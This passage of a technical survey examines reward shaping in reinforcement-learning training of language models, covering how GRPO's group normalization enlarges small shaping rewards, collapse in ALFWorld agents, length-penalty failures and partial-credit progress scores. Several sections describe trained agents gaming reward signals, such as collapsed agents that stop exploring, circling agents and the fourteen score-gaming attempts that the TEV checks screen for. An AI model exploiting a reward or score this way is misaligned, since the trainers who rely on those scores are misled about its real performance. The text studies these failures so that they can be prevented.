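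With Qwen2.5-1.5B on hard MATH problems, this reward led outcome rewards by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the continuations took up 91% of all generated tokens. The run with step rewards made 50 updates before using up its token budget, while the run with outcome rewards made 584. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each method and training on outcomes alone. The last two rows replace the continuations with a critic that predicts V from the model's internal activations.

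| Step reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| Critic, change in predicted value | −0.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Critic, used only as a baseline | +0.7 points | −0.7 points |

The gap is smaller in time than in tokens because the program generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them. In the second column, training stops when the faster run has used its token budget, so slow methods have little time to catch up. In a separate study with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues therefore gave the step rewards as much time as outcome training needed to use its budget. Step rewards still trailed outcome training by 3.3 points with four continuations and by 1.1 points with one, though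 the 1.1-point difference could be due to chance.

Step rewards can also lower accuracy even when they push the model's updates in the right direction. In another experiment with the same model, Singh and colleagues gave the step rewards five times the weight of the outcome advantage. The updates stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy, yet accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The model's outputs became much more random and moved far from the original model's, which is consistent with over-optimization.

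*PRPO* (2026) also offers evidence for step rewards. It normalizes PRM scores, aligns them with the outcome advantage and reports consistent gains over GRPO on maths benchmarks, although it notes that the method depends on the quality of the PRM. Singh and colleagues themselves cite VinePPO, an earlier method that samples nine continuations at every step and matched ordinary PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Their own adaptation trailed outcome training by 1.1 points, but it used a different training recipe.

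The theory explains part of the disagreement. The rewards in the table estimate the value of the model in training, so they mainly reduce noise, as Setlur and colleagues' argument about provers implies. Twelve times as many updates can easily improve the model more than less noisy updates would. A separate prover or a PRM trained on step labels can add information that the model's own attempts lack, and scoring a step then takes one pass through a network instead of several sampled solutions. Even so, the critic in the table generated no extra tokens, and its small lead still disappeared once Singh and colleagues counted the 23 to 24% of training time it added.

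## How group normalization enlarges small shaping rewards

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a shaping reward that is negligible in the return can become the main influence on the update. Suppose a model writes four wrong answers to a prompt, and a shaping reward gives them between 0.01 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is about 0.011.

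| Shaping reward | Distance from the mean | Advantage | Advantage if all rewards are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.015 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.02 | −0.005 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.04 | 0.015 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

Multiplying every reward in a group by ten multiplies both the standard deviation and each reward's distance from the group mean by ten, so the advantages stay the same. Without shaping, a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones has advantages of 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. A group whose answers all fail and whose rewards differ only through shaping therefore influences the update about as strongly as a group with a correct answer.

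If the fourth answer is correct and earns 1.04, the three wrong ones get advantages of −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55. A difference of 0.01 in shaping reward then changes the advantage by about 0.02, compared with 0.89 in the all-fail group. The same difference in shaping reward therefore has about 40 times as much effect on the advantage when every answer fails.

The small constant δ in the denominator does little to prevent this enlargement. When δ is one millionth, a typical value, the shaping rewards in the table would have to be about 11,000 times smaller to halve the advantages. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language-model recommenders, gives the extreme case for groups of eight. If seven answers earn the same reward and the eighth earns slightly more, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. When such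 a difference is only measurement noise, chance determines which answers the update favours.

Group normalization does not enlarge small potential-based shaping rewards if the terminal potential is zero and GRPO uses one total per answer. It enlarges small shaping rewards when their totals differ between answers or when the algorithm normalizes the rewards of individual steps.

### Agents rewarded for predicting their next observation

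Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, investigated the step-by-step case in 74 preregistered training runs. In most of them, a language-model agent did household tasks in ALFWorld and earned 10 for completing one. At each step, it also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. With Φₜ as the score at step t, the shaping reward was

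λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ = 0.1.

Over an episode, these rewards add up to at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. They resemble potential-based shaping, but the potential depends on the policy's predictions, so the 1999 theorem does not apply.

The training program also treated each step as a separate sample with its own reward. It subtracted the previous step's score from that reward, but the previous score was already fixed when the agent made its next prediction, so a step could earn more only by raising its own score. The program subtracted that score only from the next step's reward, so the subtraction did not lower the reward of the step that earned it. The program then normalized rewards across all steps from a group of attempts, up to 200 steps for a group of four attempts.

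Training collapsed in all eleven runs that kept this reward throughout, divided by the group's standard deviation as usual, and had no safeguard such as filtering. The runs covered three sizes of Qwen3 model, groups of 4, 8 and 16, three values of λ, and a simulated online shop called WebShop. In final tests on 140 ALFWorld games, the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters succeeded 0%, 0.7% and 0% of the time, compared with 17.9%, 42.9% and 45.0% without the prediction reward.

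The collapsed agents predicted their observations almost perfectly because they had stopped exploring. One visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent. The collapsed agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time and issued far fewer invalid actions than the healthy one. The study's title refers to a philosophical puzzle about why a creature that tries to minimize surprise would not stay in a dark room.

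Wang explains the collapse as a feedback loop. Familiar places are easy to predict, so the update favours staying in them. The agent then completes fewer tasks, which produces more all-fail groups. In those groups, differences in prediction reward have their full effect. The share of all-fail groups reached 100% as success reached zero in both runs that tracked it.

### When the coefficient cancels

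Wang's Proposition 1 states the conditions for the cancellation. In an all-fail group, write the reward of attempt i as

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ,

where C is the task reward that all the attempts share, sᵢ is the shaping reward before multiplication by λ, and pᵢ is the penalty for invalid actions. Let σₛ and σₚ be the standard deviations of s and p within the group. If λσₛ is much larger than both σₚ and δ, the advantage approaches

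(sᵢ − mean(s)) / σₛ,

which does not contain λ. If the penalties vary much more than the shaping rewards, the advantage approaches −(pᵢ − mean(p)) / σₚ, which does not contain λ either, but now the shaping reward has almost no influence. Lowering λ therefore makes no difference until the shaping differences become comparable to the differences in penalties or to δ.

Wang tested three values of λ with the 4-billion-parameter model.

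| λ | Largest advantages in all-fail groups | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

Advantages can be this large because the program normalizes so many steps together. The largest possible advantage is about 14 when 200 values are normalized together, but only 1.5 with four.

The sweep does not prove that the shaping reward dominated in every run. The penalty for an invalid action was 0.1, ten times the smallest λ, and there is no record of how much each term contributed to the spread. The constant advantages could therefore come partly from the penalties. The baseline agents provide better evidence, because they had the same penalty and the same division by the spread but no prediction reward, and they did not collapse.

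### Training without the division

Two changes to the algorithm prevented the collapse. The table gives success rates in the final ALFWorld tests for the 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run per row.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7% |
| The same, with all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |
| The same, without division by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
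| No prediction reward and no division | 57.9% |

Without the division, the prediction reward contributed at most about 0.1 to an advantage. The last two rows differ by less than the test's uncertainty, so in this form the prediction reward did no clear harm but did not help either.

Wang also tried the reward with other algorithms, running each once. Training collapsed with GiGPO, which forms finer groups but still divides by each group's standard deviation. Training did not collapse with PPO, RLOO (which subtracts a group mean without dividing), or REINFORCE++ (which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch). The problem seems to come from dividing by the standard deviation of small groups, rather than from normalization in general.

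The change has to come early. When Wang removed the division 70 steps after an agent's success had reached zero, the agent completed no test tasks in the next 50 steps because it had no successes left to learn from. Fading out the prediction reward worked if the fade ended before performance began to decline, but a slower fade did not prevent the collapse.

Collapse can occur even without groups in which every attempt fails, as long as the task scores vary less than the shaping rewards. WebShop gives partial scores, so attempts that fall short of full success can still earn different task rewards, but the prediction reward still reduced success from 60.0% to 0.5% in a small version of the shop and from 28.5% to 0.5% in a large one.

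### The variance criterion and the early warning

Wang proposes that a shaping signal is dangerous under group normalization if it keeps varying within groups and that variation dominates the advantages. By this criterion, a signal that quickly becomes constant should do little harm, however large it is. Agents rewarded for reporting confidence soon reported it every time, and training did not collapse, although final success was somewhat below the baseline at 38.6%.

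Wang had predicted that a reward for increases in prediction accuracy would be safe, because accuracy cannot keep rising once it is perfect. But average accuracy levelled off at 92% and individual scores kept fluctuating, so the reward kept varying. The agent's final success rate was 32.1%. Wang therefore revised the criterion to cover variance throughout training instead of only at the end.

Random rewards with the same variance as the prediction reward reduced success during training from 49.5% to 23.4%. Variation alone can therefore slow learning, but complete collapse also seems to require a signal that the agent can raise through its behaviour. The reward for increases in accuracy varied and could be raised in this way, yet it did not cause a complete collapse, so these two conditions are more useful for identifying risky signals than for predicting the outcome.

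The study also offers an early-warning rule, which raises an alarm when three things have happened:

- the randomness of the agent's outputs (their entropy) has declined;
- prediction accuracy has reached 95%;
- episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length.

Falling entropy alone is a poor warning, because entropy also fell in agents that were improving at the task. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule to fourteen others. It detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised one false alarm in the other eleven runs. Several runs that collapsed later were never scored. The rule is also specific to this failure, since other shaping rewards need not lead to long episodes.

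### Filtering by the wrong score

The most common safeguard is to drop groups whose answers all pass or all fail. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) distinguishes the three algorithms by how they treat the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO drops groups where it is zero. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is zero exactly when all answers pass or all fail. With a shaping reward, answers that all fail can still have different scores, which makes the standard deviation nonzero.

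Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, measured the consequences with a length penalty. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the reward

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.3 × min(length/512, 1),

where length is in characters. A correct answer earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0, so the penalty can never rank a wrong answer above a correct one. But among wrong answers, the shortest earns the most. Accuracy was about 0.715 before training. The table gives averages over four runs of 40 steps.

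| Groups removed from the update | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.080 |
| Those in which all shaped scores are equal | 0.040 |
| Those in which all outcomes are equal | 0.754 |

While training was still healthy, the filter on shaped scores removed only about 2 of the 32 groups in a batch, whereas the filter on outcomes removed 16 to 24. Length alone would therefore have determined the advantages in at least half of the groups. The models in the first two rows ended up writing answers of about 3 to 18 tokens.

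Training lowered these models' average shaped reward, which it was supposed to increase. Before training, the average was at least about 0.715 − 0.3 = 0.415. After training, accuracy was 0.08, so the average could not exceed 0.08. The reward fell because the division gave preferences between wrong answers about as much weight as the difference between right and wrong. This failure differs from that of the circling bicycle, which did collect more of its shaped reward.

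Yu repeated the comparison with the DAPO implementation in verl, an open-source training framework, changing only the setting for which score the filter uses. DAPO replaces dropped groups by sampling more prompts. When the filter used the shaped score, DAPO never sampled a second batch in 40 steps, and final accuracy was 0.160. Filtering by the outcome instead made DAPO sample a second batch in 29 steps, and final accuracy was 0.763. Filtering by the shaped score produced no error or warning. DAPO's published recipe filters by outcome, so the problem arises when a developer adds a shaping reward and changes the setting.

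Leaving out the division also prevented the collapse. Without the division, final accuracy on GSM8K was 0.718 with no filter, 0.747 with filtering by shaped score and 0.738 with filtering by outcome. On the harder MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to zero with the division unless the filter used outcomes. Without the division, it reached 0.675 with no filter and 0.639 with the shaped-score filter.

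In a typical group where every answer fails, the shaped rewards might range from −0.30 to −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Dividing by that standard deviation produces advantages of up to about ±1.4. Without the division, the advantages are at most about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 in a group that contains both right and wrong answers.

### Shaping rewards that did not cause collapse

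Some shaping rewards were harmless within 40 steps. When Yu reversed the preference so that the longest wrong answer scored best, accuracy ended between 0.736 and 0.754 with all three filters. With a penalty for wrong answers that lacked the expected answer marker, it ended between 0.736 and 0.769. Yu suggests that a shaping reward is most dangerous when the easiest way to earn it destroys the answer. Cutting an answer short removes the solution, while adding text or a marker can leave it intact.

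This explanation is plausible but rests on one run per setting, as do the verl comparison, the runs without division and the MATH experiments. Only the main GSM8K comparison has four runs, and three of those used the same seed. The unfiltered runs varied widely, from 0.000 to 0.247, so the results do not show that filtering by shaped score is worse than no filter.

### Groups in which every answer is correct

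The coefficient also cancels when every answer in a group succeeds. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, trained an agent that answers questions about images and can crop them to look more closely. They subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each crop that did not help. Suppose four correct attempts contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 useless crops. Their rewards are 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and ordinary normalization gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A penalty of 0.005 per useless crop would give the same advantages.

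Groups in which every answer is correct can cause problems even if a designer limits shaping to correct answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with several rewards for short reasoning. Penalizing the length of all answers reduced accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 88.8% to 68.0% and average length from 5,553 tokens to 561. When only correct answers earned a bonus for brevity, one run ended at 84.4% accuracy and another at 59.6%. The 59.6% result is consistent with strong pressure to shorten answers in such groups.

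Lee and colleagues also report that training collapsed when the length term for wrong answers had a weight of only 0.01. That experiment is hard to interpret because their formula rewards longer wrong answers, but they explain the result as if it rewarded shorter ones. They argue that advantages grow without limit as lengths become more similar. But by their own calculation, two wrong answers of different lengths always have advantages of +1 and −1, so normalization enlarges a tiny difference only to the size of an ordinary one.

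*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) considers training without an answer key, where the majority answer counts as correct. In a unanimous group, a small auxiliary reward then produces advantages of ordinary size, even when the group agrees on a wrong answer.

### The case for normalization

Dividing by the standard deviation has benefits when rewards are pass or fail. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret it as adapting the step size to each prompt. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)). In a simplified model, they prove that a prompt's gradient changes slowly when this standard deviation is small, so larger steps are safe. The standard deviation is 0.3 for a prompt with p = 0.1 and 0.5 for one with p = 0.5, so the division increases the harder prompt's weight by a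 factor of 1.67 relative to the easier one's.

In their experiments on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, normalization raised training accuracy midway through training by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. Wang's ALFWorld baseline did better without the division, so the benefit depends on the task.

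The theory of Ge and colleagues assumes rewards of 0 or 1, which limits how much dividing by the group's standard deviation can enlarge reward differences. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the standard deviation of eight pass-or-fail rewards is between 0.354 and 0.535 unless all of them are equal, so the divisor varies by a factor of only about 1.5. With a shaping reward, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily small, and a small value no longer means that the prompt is especially easy or hard. *RAGEN-2* (2026) adds that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise: if a prompt's reward variance falls by half and nothing else changes, the lower bound on the variance of its normalized update doubles.

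### A bonus that disappears

Normalization can also remove the effect of a shaping reward completely. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens when every correct answer in a group gets the same bonus. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and a bonus raises their reward from 1 to 1.3. The mean rises from 0.25 to 0.325 and the standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.56, so each correct answer still has an advantage of 1.73. For the same reason, a terminal potential equal to a multiple of the outcome reward has no effect in GRPO if there are no other rewards.

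One example is T-GRPO, a method meant to teach video models to pay attention to the order of events. It adds 0.3 to the reward for every correct answer if the model does at least as well on the original video as on a version with shuffled frames. On a benchmark that requires correct answers about both videos in a closely matched pair, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.8% with T-GRPO and 48.2% with ordinary GRPO, a difference that could be due to chance. Group normalization also did not fully cancel the bonus, because the model earned a separate reward for correct formatting, and the bonus changed the balance between the correctness and formatting rewards.

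Du and colleagues do not claim that all such bonuses cancel. Their method also trains on answers about reversed or mirrored videos, where the reward depends on whether each answer changes as it should. These rewards differ between answers, so normalization does not cancel them. The method scored 54.8% on the same benchmark.

### Choices for a practitioner

A lower coefficient is unlikely to help. Wang's sweep suggests this, and when Yu reduced the length penalty from 0.3 to 0.1, accuracy was still 0.055 without a filter and 0.033 with the shaped-score filter.

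Filtering by outcome has the best-replicated support, and it does not need a perfect checker. When Yu randomly reversed 5% or 15% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, accuracy still ended at about 0.75, in one run each. The main drawback is lost data. In ALFWorld, Wang's filter discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step. Filtering also discards information about which failures came closest to success, which some methods use.

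Leaving out the division keeps those groups and preserves the scale that the designer chose. It prevented collapse in both studies and at several model sizes, but mostly in single runs. The preference for short wrong answers remains, though with less weight, and a large coefficient could still make that preference harmful. The designer also gives up the benefits that Ge and colleagues describe.

A compromise is to normalize the outcome reward as usual but only subtract the mean from the shaping reward. Peng and colleagues did this with their penalty for useless crops, and ignored the penalty in groups where every attempt failed. In the earlier example, the four correct attempts would get advantages between −0.075 and 0.075. Their agent averaged 76.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 64.5% when they normalized the combined reward. The second version also lacked a lower limit on the divisor,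 so the difference can't be attributed to the normalization method alone. Dividing the shaping reward by its own standard deviation is a worse option. When Wang tried this with a cap on the result, success fell to 27.9% and 32.1% in two runs, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for their baselines.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch gives less weight to groups whose rewards differ less. The REINFORCE++ run supports this choice, although its success rate was 48.4%, compared with 55.2% without the prediction reward. Ge and colleagues found that, for pass-or-fail rewards on a small model, dividing by the batch's standard deviation did worse than dividing by each group's own.

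A designer can also take the signal out of the reward and instead add a loss that trains the model to reproduce the correct predictions. In Wang's three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised average success from 44.1% to 59.5%. But training on shuffled predictions or random words worked at least as well, so the improvement apparently didn't come from the content of the predictions. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on the correct predictions collapsed.

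This enlargement matters more when all the answers in a group often have the same outcome, and a developer can measure how often that happens before adding a shaping reward. A 7-billion-parameter model that solved 91.3% of GSM8K problems produced at most one all-fail group per batch of 32, so Yu expected little pressure towards short wrong answers. Developers are more likely to add shaping rewards when successes are rare, which is also when all-fail groups are common.

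## Rewarding partial progress at the cost of invariance

On tasks that a model almost never completes, a developer may have to change the objective to get any training signal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains no success is

(1 − p)ᴳ.

The probability that all eight attempts in a group fail is 66% at a success rate of 5% and 92% at 1%. Doubling the group size to 16 still leaves a 44% probability at the 5% success rate. GRPO learns nothing from these groups if the outcome is the only reward. Adding a potential-based reward with a terminal potential of zero does not change this when each attempt's rewards are summed into one total.

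Redistributing credit within an attempt does not help either when every attempt in a group fails. *ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's actions with a graph of steps from successful attempts. In a successful attempt, it removes the credit for actions that match no valid step. In a failed one, it shifts the blame towards actions that precede many steps without progress. This raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld by 16.7 points over ordinary GRPO. But the method multiplies the ordinary advantage by a factor for each action, and in an all-fail group that advantage is zero, so the result is zero too.

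### Scoring an unfinished workspace

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) rewards progress even when an attempt fails. Hu and colleagues built 1,170 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer terminal, such as turning six months of messy retail data into a clean database. An untrained model with 27 billion parameters passed 3.2% of the tasks it tried, with one attempt at each. If it had the same chance on every task, 46% of groups of 24 attempts, the size used in training, would contain no success. The true share is probably higher, because the successes come mostly from the easier tasks.

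To build each task, a program generates the correct data, writes them to input files and then damages the files in known ways, for example by duplicating or deleting records. The correct result of each stage is therefore known in advance, and a scoring program can compare the agent's files with it after every turn.

The scoring program divides the task into checkpoints, with weights w that add up to 1, and gives each checkpoint a partial score between 0 and 1. The credit c for a checkpoint is the lowest score among that checkpoint and all its prerequisites. Progress is the weighted sum

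Φ(s) = Σ w c(s).

Suppose a task has three checkpoints, each dependent on the one before: the database structure (weight 0.3), the sales table (0.3) and the monthly totals (0.4). If their partial scores are 1, 0.5 and 1, the prerequisite rule gives them credits of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so progress is 0.65. Without the rule, progress would be 0.85, even though the totals are calculated from a half-finished table.

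The reward for an attempt that ends in workspace s_T is

R = (1 if the agent passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 Φ(s_T).

To pass, the agent must submit its work and a strict verifier must accept it. An agent that completes the files but runs out of context before submitting them earns 0.25.

The second term sums the changes in the potential 0.25Φ. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave this potential nonzero at terminal states, which gives up policy invariance but lets failed attempts earn different rewards.

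In an all-fail group, the progress score is the whole objective, so mistakes in it matter more than mistakes in a potential that cancels. Hu and colleagues therefore admit a task only if its score passes three kinds of automatic check:

- **Anchored.** The untouched workspace and 14 attempts to game the score, such as empty files or copied inputs, must earn 0. The score must be 1 exactly when the strict verifier would accept the files.
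- **Monotone.** The score must rise to 1 along a reference solution and fall when an agent destroys finished work.
- **Independent.** The scoring program must share no code with the verifier or the reference solutions, so that a bug in one does not carry over to another.

These checks also explain why Hu and colleagues expect to avoid the collapse that Wang found with a prediction reward. An agent should not be able to raise this score without producing more of the correct files. But the checks cover only 14 ways of gaming the score, and an agent may find others during training.

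To test how much signal the score adds, the untrained and trained versions of the 27-billion-parameter model each made eight attempts at each of 12 versions of the retail task. None of the 192 attempts passed, so an outcome reward would have taught the model nothing. Final progress varied within all 24 groups of eight attempts, ranging from 0.05 to 1 overall. In one attempt, the trained model completed the database but failed because it did not submit it.

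### Comparison with sparse and direct rewards

Hu and colleagues compared several rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks. They tested it on 18 computing and maths tasks from a separate benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts at each.

| Reward | Mean score | Mean of the best score in five attempts | Attempts that passed | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
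| Before training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome and current progress at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome and change in progress, one average for the whole attempt | 0.28 | 0.35 | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome and change in progress, a separate average for each turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 7% | 11% |

The outcome reward produced no improvement. It also took 16.7 GPU-hours per update, compared with 9.0 for the full method in the last row, probably because the training program discards groups with equal rewards and has to sample new ones.

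Rewarding the current level of progress at every turn produced an equally good mean score, but it gave agents repeated rewards for the same good workspace. Agents trained this way wrote longer attempts and more often ran out of context before submitting.

The last two rows differ only in the baseline. In both, the return from a turn onwards is the outcome plus 0.25 times the progress the agent still makes. Late turns have less progress left to gain, so comparing them with an average for the whole attempt undervalues them. The full method instead compares each turn with the same turn in the other attempts.

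The evidence that the progress reward leads to more complete solutions is weak. The difference between 6% and 11% is one task out of 18, and each row comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues argue that the pass rates they report would reveal any distortion of the objective, but the clearest gain in this comparison is in the mean score, which itself gives partial credit.

The 27-billion-parameter model improved more. After training, it passed five of the 18 tasks at least once, up from three. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also passed five. The detailed comparison of rewards covers only the smaller model, so it is unclear how much of the larger model's gain comes from the reward rather than the new tasks.

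### When the reward prefers the policy that never passes

Every passing attempt earns 1.25, and every failing attempt earns at most 0.25. So if some policy can pass every time, the optimal policies are the same with and without the progress term. The reasoning bonus of Zhang and colleagues does not have this property.

The reward does not preserve the ranking of policies that sometimes fail. A policy that passes 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.15 × 1.25 = 0.1875 on average. Another that never passes but always reaches a progress of 0.9 earns 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so training on this reward favours it.

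Hu and colleagues derive a limit on such reversals. Let the two policies pass with probabilities p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is the lower. The worse policy does best if all its failures end almost complete and the better policy's failures end with nothing. Even then it can earn more only if

p₂ − p₁ < 0.25(1 − p₁)/1.25 = 0.2(1 − p₁).

A policy can therefore never outrank one whose success rate is more than 20 percentage points higher. A smaller coefficient lowers this limit. In the example, the first policy needs a success rate above 18% to earn more reward than the second, but with a coefficient of 0.05 it would need only about 4.3%.

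This limit applies to average rewards, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can push a model in the wrong direction well beyond it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, four with a safe strategy that never passes and four with a risky one that sometimes does. There is a 52% chance that all four risky attempts fail, in which case each gets an advantage of −1 and each safe attempt gets +1. If exactly one risky attempt passes, it gets about +2.55, but the other three get about −0.70 each. The total in favour of the risky strategy is then only 0.45, compared with 4 against it when all attempts fail. On average over all outcomes, the update favours the safe strategy unless the risky one passes about 31% of the time. Even a tiny coefficient would lower this figure only to about 25%, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient when every attempt in the group fails.

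It is unclear whether this affected Hu and colleagues' training. They refer to GRPO's formula, which includes the division, but describe each turn's advantage as the return minus the group mean.

*Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar design for maths problems that a model solves by writing code. A wrong final answer keeps a quarter of the credit for intermediate functions that work, so groups in which every answer is wrong still provide a signal. A correct answer in the right format earns at least 1.60, more than any wrong answer can. This again ranks individual answers correctly, but it may misrank policies that sometimes fail.

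### Partial credit for separate requirements

Few tasks have a progress score this detailed. A simpler option is to reward the share of requirements that an answer meets. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), for example, an answer that satisfies two of three checklist items earns 2/3. For code, developers can reward the share of unit tests that a program passes, but this share depends on how many tests cover each requirement. If nine of ten tests check ordinary inputs and one checks a difficult case, a program that ignores the difficult case earns 0.9. *Beyond Binary* (2026) calls a bias of this kind cardinality bias and corrects it by weighting the tests differently.

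Partial credit can slow learning even if complete answers always earn the most. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by how they affect the speed at which policy-gradient training improves the true reward.

| Error in the training reward | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output earns more than the best one | Harmful, because training can settle on the bad output |
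| A bad output that is initially likelier than the best one earns a middling reward | Harmful, because training can stall there |
| An output gets a wrong reward that is below the model's initial average | Benign, unless the output is the best one |
| An output that the model almost never produces gets a wrong reward | Benign |
| A mediocre output that is initially likelier than the best one earns a low reward | Beneficial, because training does not stall there |

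The beneficial case follows from how a policy gradient distributes probability. In their simplified model, each output has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and the logit changes at a rate equal to

(probability of the output) × (its reward − the average reward).

In one of their simulations, the best output has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 5%. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad outputs with a reward of −1 share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so the best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the best output's probability initially falls. If the mediocre output's reward were also −1, the average would be −0.9 and only the best output would be above it, so its probability would rise from the start.

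Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that making one output more likely does not directly change the logit of another. When the best and the mediocre output are similar, learning one helps the model learn the other, and training may reach the best one only if the mediocre one earns partial credit. An almost complete database is probably similar to a complete one, so partial credit is safer there than the theorem suggests.

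Giving less credit for narrow failures also weakens the pull towards them, but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time, narrowly fails 50% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. If a narrow failure earns half as much as a success, the logit of narrow failure grows about 16 times as fast as that of success. The reward of Hu and colleagues gives less credit at a progress of 0.9, and the logit of narrow failure then grows about four times as fast.

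Shang and colleagues tested partial credit in practice by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the response followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Experiments with a Llama and an OLMo model gave similar results.

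The all-or-nothing reward was unreliable, however. With the unequal pair, the model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some other unequal pairs, the model learned both instructions quickly under half credit but failed to learn both under the all-or-nothing reward, often because it almost never followed both at the start. The initial success rates therefore do not fully determine which reward is better.

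One compromise is to give partial credit until the model produces complete successes, then switch to the outcome reward. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this did better than using the outcome reward from the start on tasks with an initial success rate near zero. The switch also removes the incentive to settle for a narrow failure, provided the model has learned to succeed often enough to keep learning without partial credit.

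### Milestone bonuses written by language models

Someone still has to decide which intermediate achievements to reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* has a language model decide by writing a reward function in Python for agents in small grid worlds. In the DoorKey task, for instance, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The language model either writes the function once or revises it up to three times after short trial runs. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

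| Task | No bonuses | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 × 8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The worst functions rewarded actions that the agent could repeat. One gave 0.02 for every step forward in DoorKey, and the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Another first draft gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step while holding the key. Its success rate in the trial run was 29%. After three revisions, the function penalized the agent for staying in place too long and no longer rewarded it for holding the key, and the success rate reached 99%.

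An agent cannot collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route it prefers. The risk is smaller in DoorKey, because the agent has to pick up the key and open the door in every successful attempt. Without discounting, the bonuses for these two steps therefore add the same amount to every success. In FourRooms, the agent only has to reach the goal, so there is no such milestone to reward. Even the bonuses that people designed for FourRooms reduced the success rate.

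The gains from revision are less certain than they appear in the table, because the revision prompts also contained general advice about common mistakes. In a fairer comparison, the first prompt described the programming interface in full and recommended one-time milestones over repeated bonuses. With Claude Opus 5, the first draft then reached 91.1% in DoorKey and 84.2% in KeyCorridor, and revision raised both to 99.9%. None of the six differences across three language models and these two tasks was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Good initial instructions may therefore account for much of the improvement.

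## Checking that training still improves output quality

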